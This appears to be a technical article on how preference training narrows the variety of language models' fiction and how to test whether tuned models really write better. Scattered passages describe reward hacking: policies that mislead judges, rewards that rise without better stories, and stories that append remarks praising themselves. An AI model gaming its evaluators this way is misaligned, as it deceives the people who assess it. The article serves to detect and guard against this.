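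π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( (r(y) − c) / β )

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r(y) / β).

Take a prompt for which the starting model uses three openings, and suppose the scorer slightly prefers the most common one.

| | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 1.0 | 50% | 53% | 78% | 99.6% |
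| Opening B | 0.9 | 30% | 29% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Opening C | 0.8 | 20% | 18% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Average reward | | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Chance that two stories open alike | | 38% | 40% | 65% | 99% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters would prefer opening A to opening B. That is nearly an even split, yet at β = 0.02 a reader would almost never see B. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 adds less than 0.03 to the average reward and removes nearly all the remaining variety.

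If all three openings had the same reward, the ideal policy would keep them at 50%, 30% and 20%. Even then, real training can narrow the output. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every answer in the right format earned the same reward. After DPO on a fixed set of pairs, the number of different names, cities and occupations averaged 20.4% of the number of valid answers. After online DPO, which drew new pairs from the current policy throughout training, the figure was 8.5%. In online training, a name that becomes common by chance also becomes common in the next round's training pairs, and nothing in the reward brings the others back.

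### A preference for the familiar

Raters may also push training towards typical stories. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to take in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and add it to the reward:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r* is the true quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The starting model's log-probability measures how typical a text is, since pretraining taught the model what people usually write. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

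π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r*(x, y) / β )

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which favours whatever the starting model already wrote most often. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Even if the three openings were equally good, A's share would rise from 50% to 97%.

The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a collection of assistant replies that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which both replies were rated equally correct, and found that raters considered the more predictable reply more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure predictability, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

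These numbers don't apply directly to stories, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. For a 500-token story, the conversion would divide α by 500 and reduce the exponent from 6.7 to about 1.01. The bias would still matter. At β = 0.1, it would triple the odds of a story whose tokens were on average 22% more probable than another's, though this effect is much weaker than the example with three openings suggests. Predictable replies may also be clearer, in which case part of α reflects a sound judgement of quality.

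In fiction, the bias seems to depend on who the raters are. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected five-sentence stories and found that non-experts gave lower marks to stories that differed in meaning from the rest, while experts gave them higher marks. A model trained on crowd workers' votes would probably write more typical stories than one trained on experts' votes, even with the same optimiser.

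### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, measured how similar the resulting stories can be. They gave five bare requests, such as "Tell me a story", to four small models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model OLMo 7B Thinking. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, for 20,000 stories in total.

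At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and one place, the lighthouse. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories and Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

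A model is most likely to fall back on its default story when the request names no subject. Hamilton and Mimno report seeing similar behaviour with more complex prompts and larger models, but their figures cover only requests without a subject, made to these four models.

To find where the words came from, they searched the training data of OLMo 3, which its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published. The words were rare in the web pages used for pretraining. They were more common in the later stages:

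| Stage of training | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The rising share points to the preference data, as Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but supervised fine-tuning supplied more than twice as many of these stories as the other two stages together. In the preference pairs, the researchers counted only the preferred version. DPO learns from the difference between the two versions, so if Elias appeared equally often in the rejected stories, those pairs would hardly have taught the model to use him. Counting both versions, or sampling stories from the model after each stage, would test this more directly.

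A small preference among raters could be enough to make a word much more common. Suppose a model used one of the words in 3.0% of its stories before preference training, and raters chose stories with that word over stories without it 63% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.55. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would then use the word in 88% of its stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, which are common in the fine-tuning stories, leaving safe choices such as the lighthouse keeper. They leave testing this to future work.

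### Sameness across models, poems and plots

Using models from several companies doesn't restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between lists, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models called it a river in most answers and a weaver in most of the others.

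These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but the two answers in a pair are mostly to different requests, and Jiang and colleagues offer these scores only as a guide to the scale. Some requests also ask for slogans or product descriptions, where any two sensible answers will share words.

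More random sampling helped only a little. The *temperature* setting controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Jiang and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 2.0 and used a filter (min-p) to remove the least plausible tokens, but 61.2% of the similarities were still above 0.8.

Repetition can be counted more precisely in poems, because many have a fixed form. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected over 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

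Their rhymes were just as concentrated. Depending on the model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The comparison is rough because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words at least once. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they can produce varied verse but rarely do. If they are right, a remedy may only need to make a model use more of what it has already learned.

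A model that no longer used "light" or Elias could still tell only one kind of story. *StoryScope* (2026) examines plots instead of words. Its software describes each story with 304 features, such as the order of events and how openly the story states its theme. Across 61,608 stories, these features alone separated human from machine writing with a score of 93.2% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The machine stories stated their themes more openly, linked causes to effects more neatly and more often told events in order. The human stories varied more in structure.

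The features don't capture everything their names suggest. According to *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), the perspective features, for example, are not a complete measure of narrative voice. The features also scored 68.4% at telling six sources apart, compared with about 17% for guessing if the sources were equally common. Models therefore have recognisable plot habits of their own, similar to Gemma's pleas, as well as shared ones.

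### What narrows before any reward

Models lose some of their variety before reward training starts. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages of Tulu 3, an open family of models with published versions from each stage. They defined variety as 100% minus the average similarity of poems written for the same prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter model, variety fell from 45.4% after pretraining to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

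Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounted for 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost. The relative losses were similar, however, since each stage roughly halved the variety it started with. Some of the pretrained model's variety may have been of little use, because a pretrained model easily strays from what the prompt asks for.

By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Liu's evidence includes TruthfulQA, a set of questions about facts and common misconceptions, and a model may well lose variety at different training stages for factual answers than for poems. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) observes that the few studies of creative writing usually compare a pretrained model with one finished assistant, which can't separate the effects of the stages.

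The chat format may also make stories more alike. Assistants receive each request inside a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Yun and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that these templates restrict a model's creativity. A plausible reason is that the markers always come before text in the same helpful voice in the fine-tuning data, so the model learns to produce that voice whenever they appear.

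A developer who corrects only the reward would therefore start from a model that has already lost much of its range. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that continues pretraining on a varied collection of creative writing before applying reinforcement learning.

### Choosing unusual winners

DivPO, a method by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes only which pairs DPO learns from. Ordinary DPO on a model's own drafts takes the highest-scoring draft as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. In DivPO, the winner is the most unusual of the drafts that score at or near the top, and the loser is the most ordinary of those that score at or near the bottom.

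A setting called ρ determines how close a draft's score must be to the highest or lowest score for its prompt before the draft can win or lose. If the scores for a prompt run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 30%, any draft scoring at least 9 can win and any draft scoring at most 5 can lose. A draft counts as unusual if the model gave it a low probability, if it uses rare words, or if a judge picks it out as different.

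The paper's headline figure for stories is a 74.6% increase in variety over DPO, with quality 6.4% lower. That figure is for lists of five keywords that might appear in a story with a given title. To get actual stories, the researchers gave the keywords to an untuned Llama model, which wrote 16 one-paragraph stories for each title:

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score |
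|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At ρ = 30%, the setting used for the headline figure, the stories have 15% more distinct words than those generated from DPO's keywords, and their quality score is about 2% lower. Raising ρ further increases variety, but the quality score falls faster at higher values.

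ArmoRM, a general reward model, both selected the training pairs and supplied these quality scores, so the scores are a weak check on one danger of this method. Because reward models are least reliable on unusual text, the most unusual draft with a high score is more likely than most to be overrated.

### Giving rare stories more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) kept the pairs but changed how much each one counts. They used stories from r/WritingPrompts, where many people answer the same prompt, and calculated each story's *deviation*, or how far it was from the others in meaning and style. They then multiplied each pair's DPO loss by the winning story's deviation.

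The researchers rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and they add up to the number of stories. Four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 from the rest would get weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The model learns twice as much from the most unusual story as from each of the middle two, and nothing from the most typical one when it is the preferred story. This wastes data when a prompt has few stories. With only four per prompt, quality dropped, and the researchers restored it by giving every story a weight of at least 0.1 or by selecting better stories to begin with. Both fixes reduced variety somewhat.

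The best version, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, came close to the variety of the human stories. A reward model trained on Reddit votes scored its quality only slightly below GPT-4o's. The difference in variety is clear in the two models' stories for the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new king or an heir who doubts himself, and the fourth was about a newly promoted manager who does the same. The trained model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who meets spirits while diving. The last two stray some way from the prompt, which is a risk of rewarding stories for being different from other people's answers.

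Human judges compared sets of four stories, although the judges were five of the researchers themselves, working without knowing which model had written which set:

| | New model v. GPT-4o | New model v. ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Set with the best story | 68% v. 24% | 50% v. 34% |
| More varied set | 100% v. 0% | 62% v. 26% |

The comparison with GPT-4o gives little evidence about the effect of the weighting, because ordinary DPO on the same human stories also produced much more variety than GPT-4o. The comparison with DPO isolates that effect, and it shows a clear gain in variety, but the lead in quality could be chance. To save effort, the judges read summaries instead of the full stories, so they compared plots and could not judge the prose. In the comparison with DPO, they also agreed only weakly about which set was more varied.

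Chung and colleagues trained models with their method and with DivPO on the same Reddit data. Their method gave more variety, while DivPO tended to get slightly higher quality scores. They used a fixed set of human stories and leave open whether the weighting would also work in online training, where the policy writes the stories and can stop producing unusual ones.

### Asking for a distribution

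*Verbalized sampling* needs no training. The user or the software asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can add that every probability should be below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model answers each kind of request with its most typical response. That response is the stock story when the request is for one story, but a spread of different stories when the request is for a set with probabilities.

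A model asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye," wrote three, all about a woman named Elara who has vanished and left behind a man called Liam. When asked for a distribution of stories instead, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a disc jockey who collapses during a song. In the Tulu model after DPO, asking for a distribution raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, two thirds of the pretrained model's level.

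Thirty people from Prolific rated pairs of texts for each task, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of texts | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produces nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the probabilities seem to matter. Probabilities don't always help, though. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), models told only to generate all the answers to simple questions gave about as many different correct answers as when they were also asked for probabilities, and GPT-4o gave slightly more. Those questions have fixed sets of answers, so the result may not apply to fiction.

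The people in Zhang and colleagues' study rated variety, not quality. The 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores that the paper reports for verbalized sampling matches the rise in the variety of poems, so it doesn't mean that readers liked the texts better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, using a rubric. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality scores, though less for larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or that asked it for more stories over several turns, raised the scores of larger models.

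The method is also more expensive, because the model has to write five stories even when the reader wants only one. If the software then shows only the story that a reward model scores highest, it brings back some of the narrowing that the prompt was meant to avoid.

### Removing stock phrases

Repeated phrases are easier to target than repeated plots, because software can list them. *Antislop* (2025) compares a model's writing with human text to find the patterns the model overuses. In one of its two methods for suppressing them, a program checks the text as the model writes it. When a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to where the phrase began and makes the model continue differently.

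This removes every listed phrase, but with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases the model produced text 69% to 96% more slowly. A story could therefore take three to 25 times as long. The second way is to train the model to avoid the phrases without slowing its writing. The training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that begin a listed phrase and stops once the alternatives are sufficiently more likely, so that the rest of the model changes as little as possible. *Antislop* reports that this works better than DPO on its measures, even in texts of 30,000 tokens.

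The paper reports no loss of quality from the program that monitors the text, and only minimal loss from the training. Both results come from automatic measures, and the paper calls for human raters to check them. Neither method addresses the plot, so a model that can no longer write "Elias" may still write the same lighthouse story about a character with another name.

### Rewarding the set

A more direct remedy is to reward a group of stories together. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train for quality and variety at once with a *determinantal point process*, which gives a set a higher value when its members differ. For two stories with similarity s, the value is 1 − s². Two stories with a similarity of 0.9 get 0.19, two with a similarity of 0.3 get 0.91, and two identical stories get 0. Adding a slightly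 weaker but different story therefore raises the reward more than adding a second copy of the best one.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) works on the supervised stage instead. It trains a model to insert special markers into its own text, after which the model writes more freely, as a pretrained model would. Annotators rated its texts more creative than the ordinary assistant model's in 70.3% of cases. The restored variety also helped later training. GRPO on mathematics improved results on one test by about five percentage points more when it started from this model, probably because the optimiser had more varied attempts at each problem to select from.

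All these methods depend on how they measure difference, and most compare words or overall meaning. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at two deeper patterns, the kind of opening a story has and the way its emotions rise and fall. Both still became less varied in models trained with methods designed to preserve variety. For example, a story about a bear prince and one about a president may share no names, places or phrases, yet both begin with a troubled hero alone at dawn and end in quiet acceptance. A reward that compares vocabulary or subject would count them as different.

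## Testing whether the tuned model writes better

The reward can rise during training without readers preferring the tuned model's stories to the original model's. To find out whether they do, a developer has to compare the two models' stories using a measure that played no part in training. The comparison has to be large enough to rule out luck, and it should also check for faults that don't show in a single short story.

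### An evaluator with different faults

The reference evaluator should come from a different model family than the scorer and have learned from different data. Papers on training models to write follow this rule unevenly:

| Paper | Source of the training reward | Judge in the main writing test |
|---|---|---|
| *Writer-R1* (2026) | Qwen3-32B | A critic built on a Qwen model |
| *RARE* | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
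| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 |

In *Writer-R1*, the policy, the reward model and the judge are all Qwen models, although a second test uses a DeepSeek model as the judge.

Using another company's model as the judge removes only some of the faults that the judge shares with the tuned model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that part of what looks like a judge's preference for its own answers arises on questions that the judge gets wrong. Stories have no wrong answers, but a judge that would have ended a story with a moral may also fail to mark down a story that ends with one, whoever wrote it.

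A developer can measure the overlap between the scorer's errors and the evaluator's directly, using a few hundred pairs of stories that people have already compared. Suppose each model disagrees with people on 25% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, the evaluator would repeat about a quarter of the scorer's errors. If it repeats four fifths of them, it will give high scores to most of what the policy learned to exploit, even though its accuracy is still 75%.

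The evaluator should compare the two models' stories for the same prompt, in both orders, instead of marking each story separately. In Landesberg's chat experiments, 74% of the variation in the judge's marks came from differences between prompts, and two similar answers to one prompt got identical marks about two thirds of the time. On a set of 7,000 pairs, choosing by separate marks achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice, while asking the same judge to compare the two answers achieved 61%. The set included 500 very easy pairs, which raised both figures.

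### Testing every checkpoint

The evaluator should score every checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, because the final one may be worse than an earlier one. When Motwani and colleagues trained a policy on scores from a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate against the starting model showed no consistent improvement, a pattern that a single test at the end would have missed.

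Reporting only the best checkpoint can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose ten checkpoints are all as good as the starting model, and each is compared with it 100 times. The highest-scoring checkpoint will win about 58% of its comparisons on average, purely by chance. The developer should therefore choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its result on another.

A fair result from one training run is enough for a developer deciding whether to release that model, but a claim about the training method requires several runs. Motwani and colleagues averaged five runs in their main comparison with the fixed rubric, while *RARE* reports its writing results from one.

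### EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3

Many papers skip most of this work and report a public benchmark. One of the most common for fiction is Creative Writing v3, from Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench project. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese-language guide that quotes the project's documentation, the model answers 32 prompts three times each, for 96 texts. The judge could no longer separate the best models on the previous version, so the prompts in this one ask for things language models do badly, such as humour, romance, physical movement through a space and unusual narrators.

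Claude Sonnet 4 first marks each text against a rubric, which gives the model being tested a provisional Elo rating. It then compares that model's texts with those of similarly rated models, using nine criteria. Six cover character, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, and atmosphere. The other three reward texts that avoid clichés, showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. Claude also records the size of each win with one to five plus signs, and larger wins count for more. The ratings are scaled so that DeepSeek-R1 sits at 1,500 and a small Mistral model at 200.

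Both the weighting and the scale could help explain why Motwani and colleagues' tuned model scored 577 points above its starting model although it won only 69.3% of comparisons. The lead also depended heavily on the judge. It was 577 points with GPT-5.2, 524 with DeepSeek V3.2 and only 105 with Claude Opus 4.5. Other papers have used different judges under the same benchmark name, including Claude 3.7 in *SPARD* (2026) and Claude Opus 4.7 in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026). Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the judge, the instructions and the reference models all match.

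The benchmark cuts outputs to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, so that longer texts don't win by length. This also removes the ending of any longer story. A judge that read only the first 700 words would not see the repeated epilogues in the stories of Baldo and colleagues.

The leaderboard shows repetition and overused phrases in separate columns from the rating, so a reader who looks only at the rating could miss that a highly rated model repeats itself. The project also warns that it doesn't correct for the judge preferring its own writing.

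### WritingBench

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 writing requests, of which only 242 fall under literature and art. The rest include legal, financial and academic writing. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

The usual judge is a critic that Wu, Mei and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 examples. They say they collected the examples using language models, but Wu and colleagues, who trained LongWriter-Zero, describe them as human-annotated. Five human annotators checked the critic, and it agreed with them on 83% of 300 requests. They compared pairs of responses from different models, which varied widely in ability. Agreement would probably be lower on two checkpoints of the same policy, because they write much more alike.

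The paper also shows how quickly a small model can climb. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 24,000 examples, and again on the 12,000 that their critic rated highest:

| Model | Before | All examples | Critic's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7.43 | 8.46 | 8.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.35 | 8.45 | 8.49 |

In March 2025, both models ranked above GPT-4o (8.16) and just below the leader, DeepSeek-R1 (8.55). Nearly all of their gain came from fine-tuning on the examples, whether or not the critic had selected them. Selection added only 0.03 and 0.04 points, though the paper presents the result as evidence that the critic selects good training data.

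The small models may really have become that good at these tasks, or the critic may mostly reward a thorough, well-organised style that a small model can learn from a few thousand examples. The second explanation fits WritingBench's even higher score for the gibberish-prone model in *Writing-Zero*. The critic and the Qwen model come from the same model family, but that can't be the main cause of the gains, because the Llama model gained even more.

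The critic may also not receive the whole of a long story. According to the paper, the researchers capped its input at 2,048 tokens. The average request is 1,546 tokens long, so if the cap covers the request and the response together, the critic would often receive only the first few hundred words of a story. Anyone using it on long fiction should check how much of the text it receives.

### Mazur's story benchmark

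In Lech Mazur's benchmark, models write short stories that include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a motivation and a tone. *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words and seven language models scored them from 0 to 10.

The average is precise because it covers many stories, but much of it measures whether a story uses its assigned elements. In the version that Motwani and colleagues ran, ten of the 18 criteria concern those elements. Their model's score rose from 77.0 to 80.9 out of 100, with especially large gains on those ten criteria. This shows that the model got better at following a brief, but it is weaker evidence that its prose improved.

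The benchmark has since switched from marking stories to comparing them between models. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" and stopped updating its own copy after the 8 August 2025 standings, because the new ratings depend on which models are included. A model's rating can now fall when stronger models are added, even if its stories haven't changed.

### Training towards the test

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that models' ratings on EQ-Bench's writing test correlate at 0.77 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation for Mazur's benchmark is 0.47. This doesn't discredit either test, since more capable models may also write better. But a high rank may partly reflect general ability, so a developer should compare a tuned model with the model it was tuned from rather than with other models on the leaderboard.

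A benchmark's record of agreeing with human preferences stops being reassuring once someone trains a model towards it. *SPARD* notes that win rates on Arena-Hard have a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. Yet a policy from Liu and colleagues that misleads judges did very well on the benchmark's creative-writing part. The correlation came from comparing models in general, so it doesn't show that the benchmark is reliable for a policy that has learned to exploit similar judges.

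Human votes don't prevent this either. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg explaining that the version of a model that Meta released ranked lower on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, because it hadn't been tuned for it. Developers can tune a model for any public benchmark by putting its criteria into a training rubric or by training on its prompts. *RARE*, for example, trains on 500 WritingBench prompts and tests on another 500. The test prompts are new to the policy but similar to the training prompts, so the result doesn't show how well it responds to other kinds of requests.

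Elo ratings can also mislead within a developer's own tests. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that such ratings are sensitive to redundant entries and can reinforce biases in the data. Twenty checkpoints from one training run are redundant in this way. Using each checkpoint's win rate against the starting model avoids the problem.

### How many comparisons people need to make

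Automatic tests can narrow the choice of checkpoint, but people should compare the chosen one with the starting model. They should read the stories in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Software should first remove any remarks the model adds about its own work. *Writing-RL* (2025) includes a judge's prompt with an instruction to ignore such remarks, but deleting them is safer than trusting a reader or judge to ignore them.

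The number of comparisons depends on how small a preference the developer wants to detect. Let p be the share of comparisons that the tuned model would win in the long run. The number needed is about

n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √( p(1 − p) ) )² / ( p − 0.5 )²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% when the two models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of size p. For a preference of 55%, the required number of comparisons is (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.05², or about 780.

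| Real preference for the tuned model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

At the rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, 780 comparisons would cost about $5,850 with trained readers and $1,170 with general readers. The developer should use the group whose taste the model was meant to satisfy.

Tests in papers on training models to write are usually smaller. The last column gives the smallest preference that each could detect four times in five, if every comparison produced a winner:

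| Test | Pairs of texts | Smallest detectable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues, stories | 500 | 56% |
| Li and colleagues, story continuations | 300 | 58% |
| Wu and colleagues, LongWriter-Zero | 200 | 60% |
| Jia and colleagues, Chinese writing | 166 | 61% |
| Meta's learned rubrics, stories | 20 | 80% |

For LongWriter-Zero, GPT-4.1 first judged the responses to the 200 instructions, and people then checked its verdicts. Ties weaken a test further. In Jia and colleagues' comparison of two ways to train the same model, only 46 of the 166 pairs had a winner.

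These tests are large enough to confirm a big improvement over an untuned model, and several did, but they are too small to show which of two good training recipes is better. For example, Motwani and colleagues report a 4.3-point gain on FictionBench from adding criteria gradually instead of all at once. Confirming that difference would take about 1,700 comparisons of each policy with the starting model, or about 700 direct comparisons between the two policies' stories.

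Repeated judgments of the same stories add less information than an equal number of independent judgments. FictionBench collects 280 verdicts from GPT-5.2, but they cover only 40 pairs of stories written for 20 prompts. In the human test by Motwani and colleagues, three annotators each judged the same 500 pairs, giving 1,500 votes, and they agreed far more often than independent votes would. If the annotators had similar overall preferences, their votes carry about as much information as 730 independent ones, which is still enough to place the 70.5% preference between roughly 67% and 74%. With a fixed budget, adding prompts and stories usually helps more than getting a third opinion on each pair.

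### Separating length from quality

If the tuned model writes longer stories, readers may be voting for length. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, published a ranking that controls for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. A developer can do something similar for stories by fitting

P(tuned story preferred) = σ( a + b × ln( length of tuned story / length of other story ) )

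to the readers' votes. Here b measures how much readers favour length, and σ(a) estimates how often the tuned model would win if both stories were equally long. Suppose it wins 62% of comparisons with stories that are on average 50% longer, and b is 0.8 (invented numbers). Length then accounts for about 0.32 of the 0.49 on the scale inside σ. The remaining 0.17 corresponds to a preference of only 54%.

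The calculation works only if the length ratio varies. If every tuned story is about 50% longer than its rival, the developer can't calculate whether readers liked the length or the writing. In that case the developer should set a fixed length in the prompts and check that both models keep to it. A story may also be longer because it needs another scene, so it makes sense to report the result both with and without the correction.

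### Habits that appear only across many stories

Finding habits that a comparison of two stories can't reveal requires a large sample, and counting is more reliable than impressions.

Both models write one story for each of 200 varied prompts, and software counts how many stories contain each word, name, opening phrase and closing phrase. Both models need the same prompts, because a prompt about a lighthouse will produce lighthouses from any model. Suppose a word appears in four of the starting model's stories and 20 of the tuned model's. Luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries. But software that checks 5,000 words could find a few such gaps by luck, so the developer should confirm each one on 200 new stories.

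Counting every word catches habits that a fixed list would miss. EQ-Bench's column for overused phrases covers words that language models in general use too often, and these probably don't include "galactic", the word that spread through Baldo and colleagues' stories.

Plots need a different check because they can repeat without sharing words. A person or a judge can read short summaries of ten stories written for unrelated prompts and name anything that recurs, such as an opponent who gives up after one speech. A second judge then looks for that event in new stories from both models, without knowing which model wrote each story. When several people have written stories for the same prompt, their stories show how much repetition is normal.

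A model can vary its stories from prompt to prompt and still write the same story each time it gets the same prompt. Generating several stories per prompt reveals this fault, and five stories for each of 40 prompts are enough for a first look. Readers can then choose between whole sets of stories, as the judges did for Chung and colleagues.

A drop in *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next token, is a warning sign that is easier to measure. Motwani and colleagues found that the policy trained on marks from a fixed rubric kept 73% of its original entropy, compared with 93% for their full method. The rubric-trained policy also repeated phrases more and sometimes inserted words that weren't English. But entropy measures only uncertainty about tokens, so a policy can keep it high while telling the same plot in different words.

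### Whether a long story holds together

Long stories can contain errors that no excerpt shows. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. It argues that people who vote after a few seconds miss such errors and reward impressive prose. Surge has an interest in selling slower evaluations, but the argument is plausible, and judges that read a shortened text can miss the same errors. EQ-Bench lists a separate test for longform writing, so a good result on Creative Writing v3 shouldn't be treated as evidence that a model writes long stories well.

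Before using a judge on long fiction, a developer should check that it can follow a long plot. Epoch AI describes a benchmark that tests this with 36 questions about 30 stories from the website Fiction.live. The questions cover what characters know, the order of events, and facts that the text only implies. Each story comes in several lengths, so the results show the length at which a model's accuracy starts to fall.

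A developer can adapt the idea by planting contradictions in consistent stories written by people. For example, a character who lost her left hand in the second chapter might clap in the ninth. The distance between the contradictory passages should vary from a few hundred words to many thousands. If the judge finds 30 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate is 60%.

The judge then reads the tuned model's stories in order and keeps a list of facts, such as where each character is, what each one knows and who has died. It flags every conflict, and a person checks each flagged passage, because an unreliable narrator may contradict himself on purpose. If 12 conflicts remain after this check, the real number is probably nearer 20. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so even 20 could be too low. Repeating the procedure on the starting model's stories shows whether training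 made such conflicts more or less common.

A story can also be consistent without its plot progressing. To test for this, the developer can swap two middle chapters and ask readers which version is the original. If they can't tell, later events probably don't depend on earlier ones.

### Warning signs, checks and remedies

| Warning sign | Check that reveals the cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
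| The reward rises while the outside win rate stays flat or falls | Score every checkpoint with an independent evaluator, and have people compare early and late stories | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, then collect new comparisons of the policy's current stories |
| The reward jumps within a few steps | Read 20 texts from before the jump and 20 from after it | Change the judge and restart from before the jump |
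| A gain disappears when another company's model judges | Measure how many of the scorer's errors the first evaluator repeats, then run a blind human comparison | Replace the scorer or the evaluator |
| Only one checkpoint beats the starting model | Test it again on new prompts | Train again from another random start before crediting the method |
| Most drafts for a prompt get the same mark | Count the ties within each prompt | Compare drafts in pairs, or write criteria that separate them |
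| Stories grow longer as the reward rises | Estimate the win rate at equal length | Balance length in the preference pairs, or set a length limit |
| Stories end with remarks on their own merits | Score them with and without the remarks | Remove the remarks before scoring, and penalise them in training |
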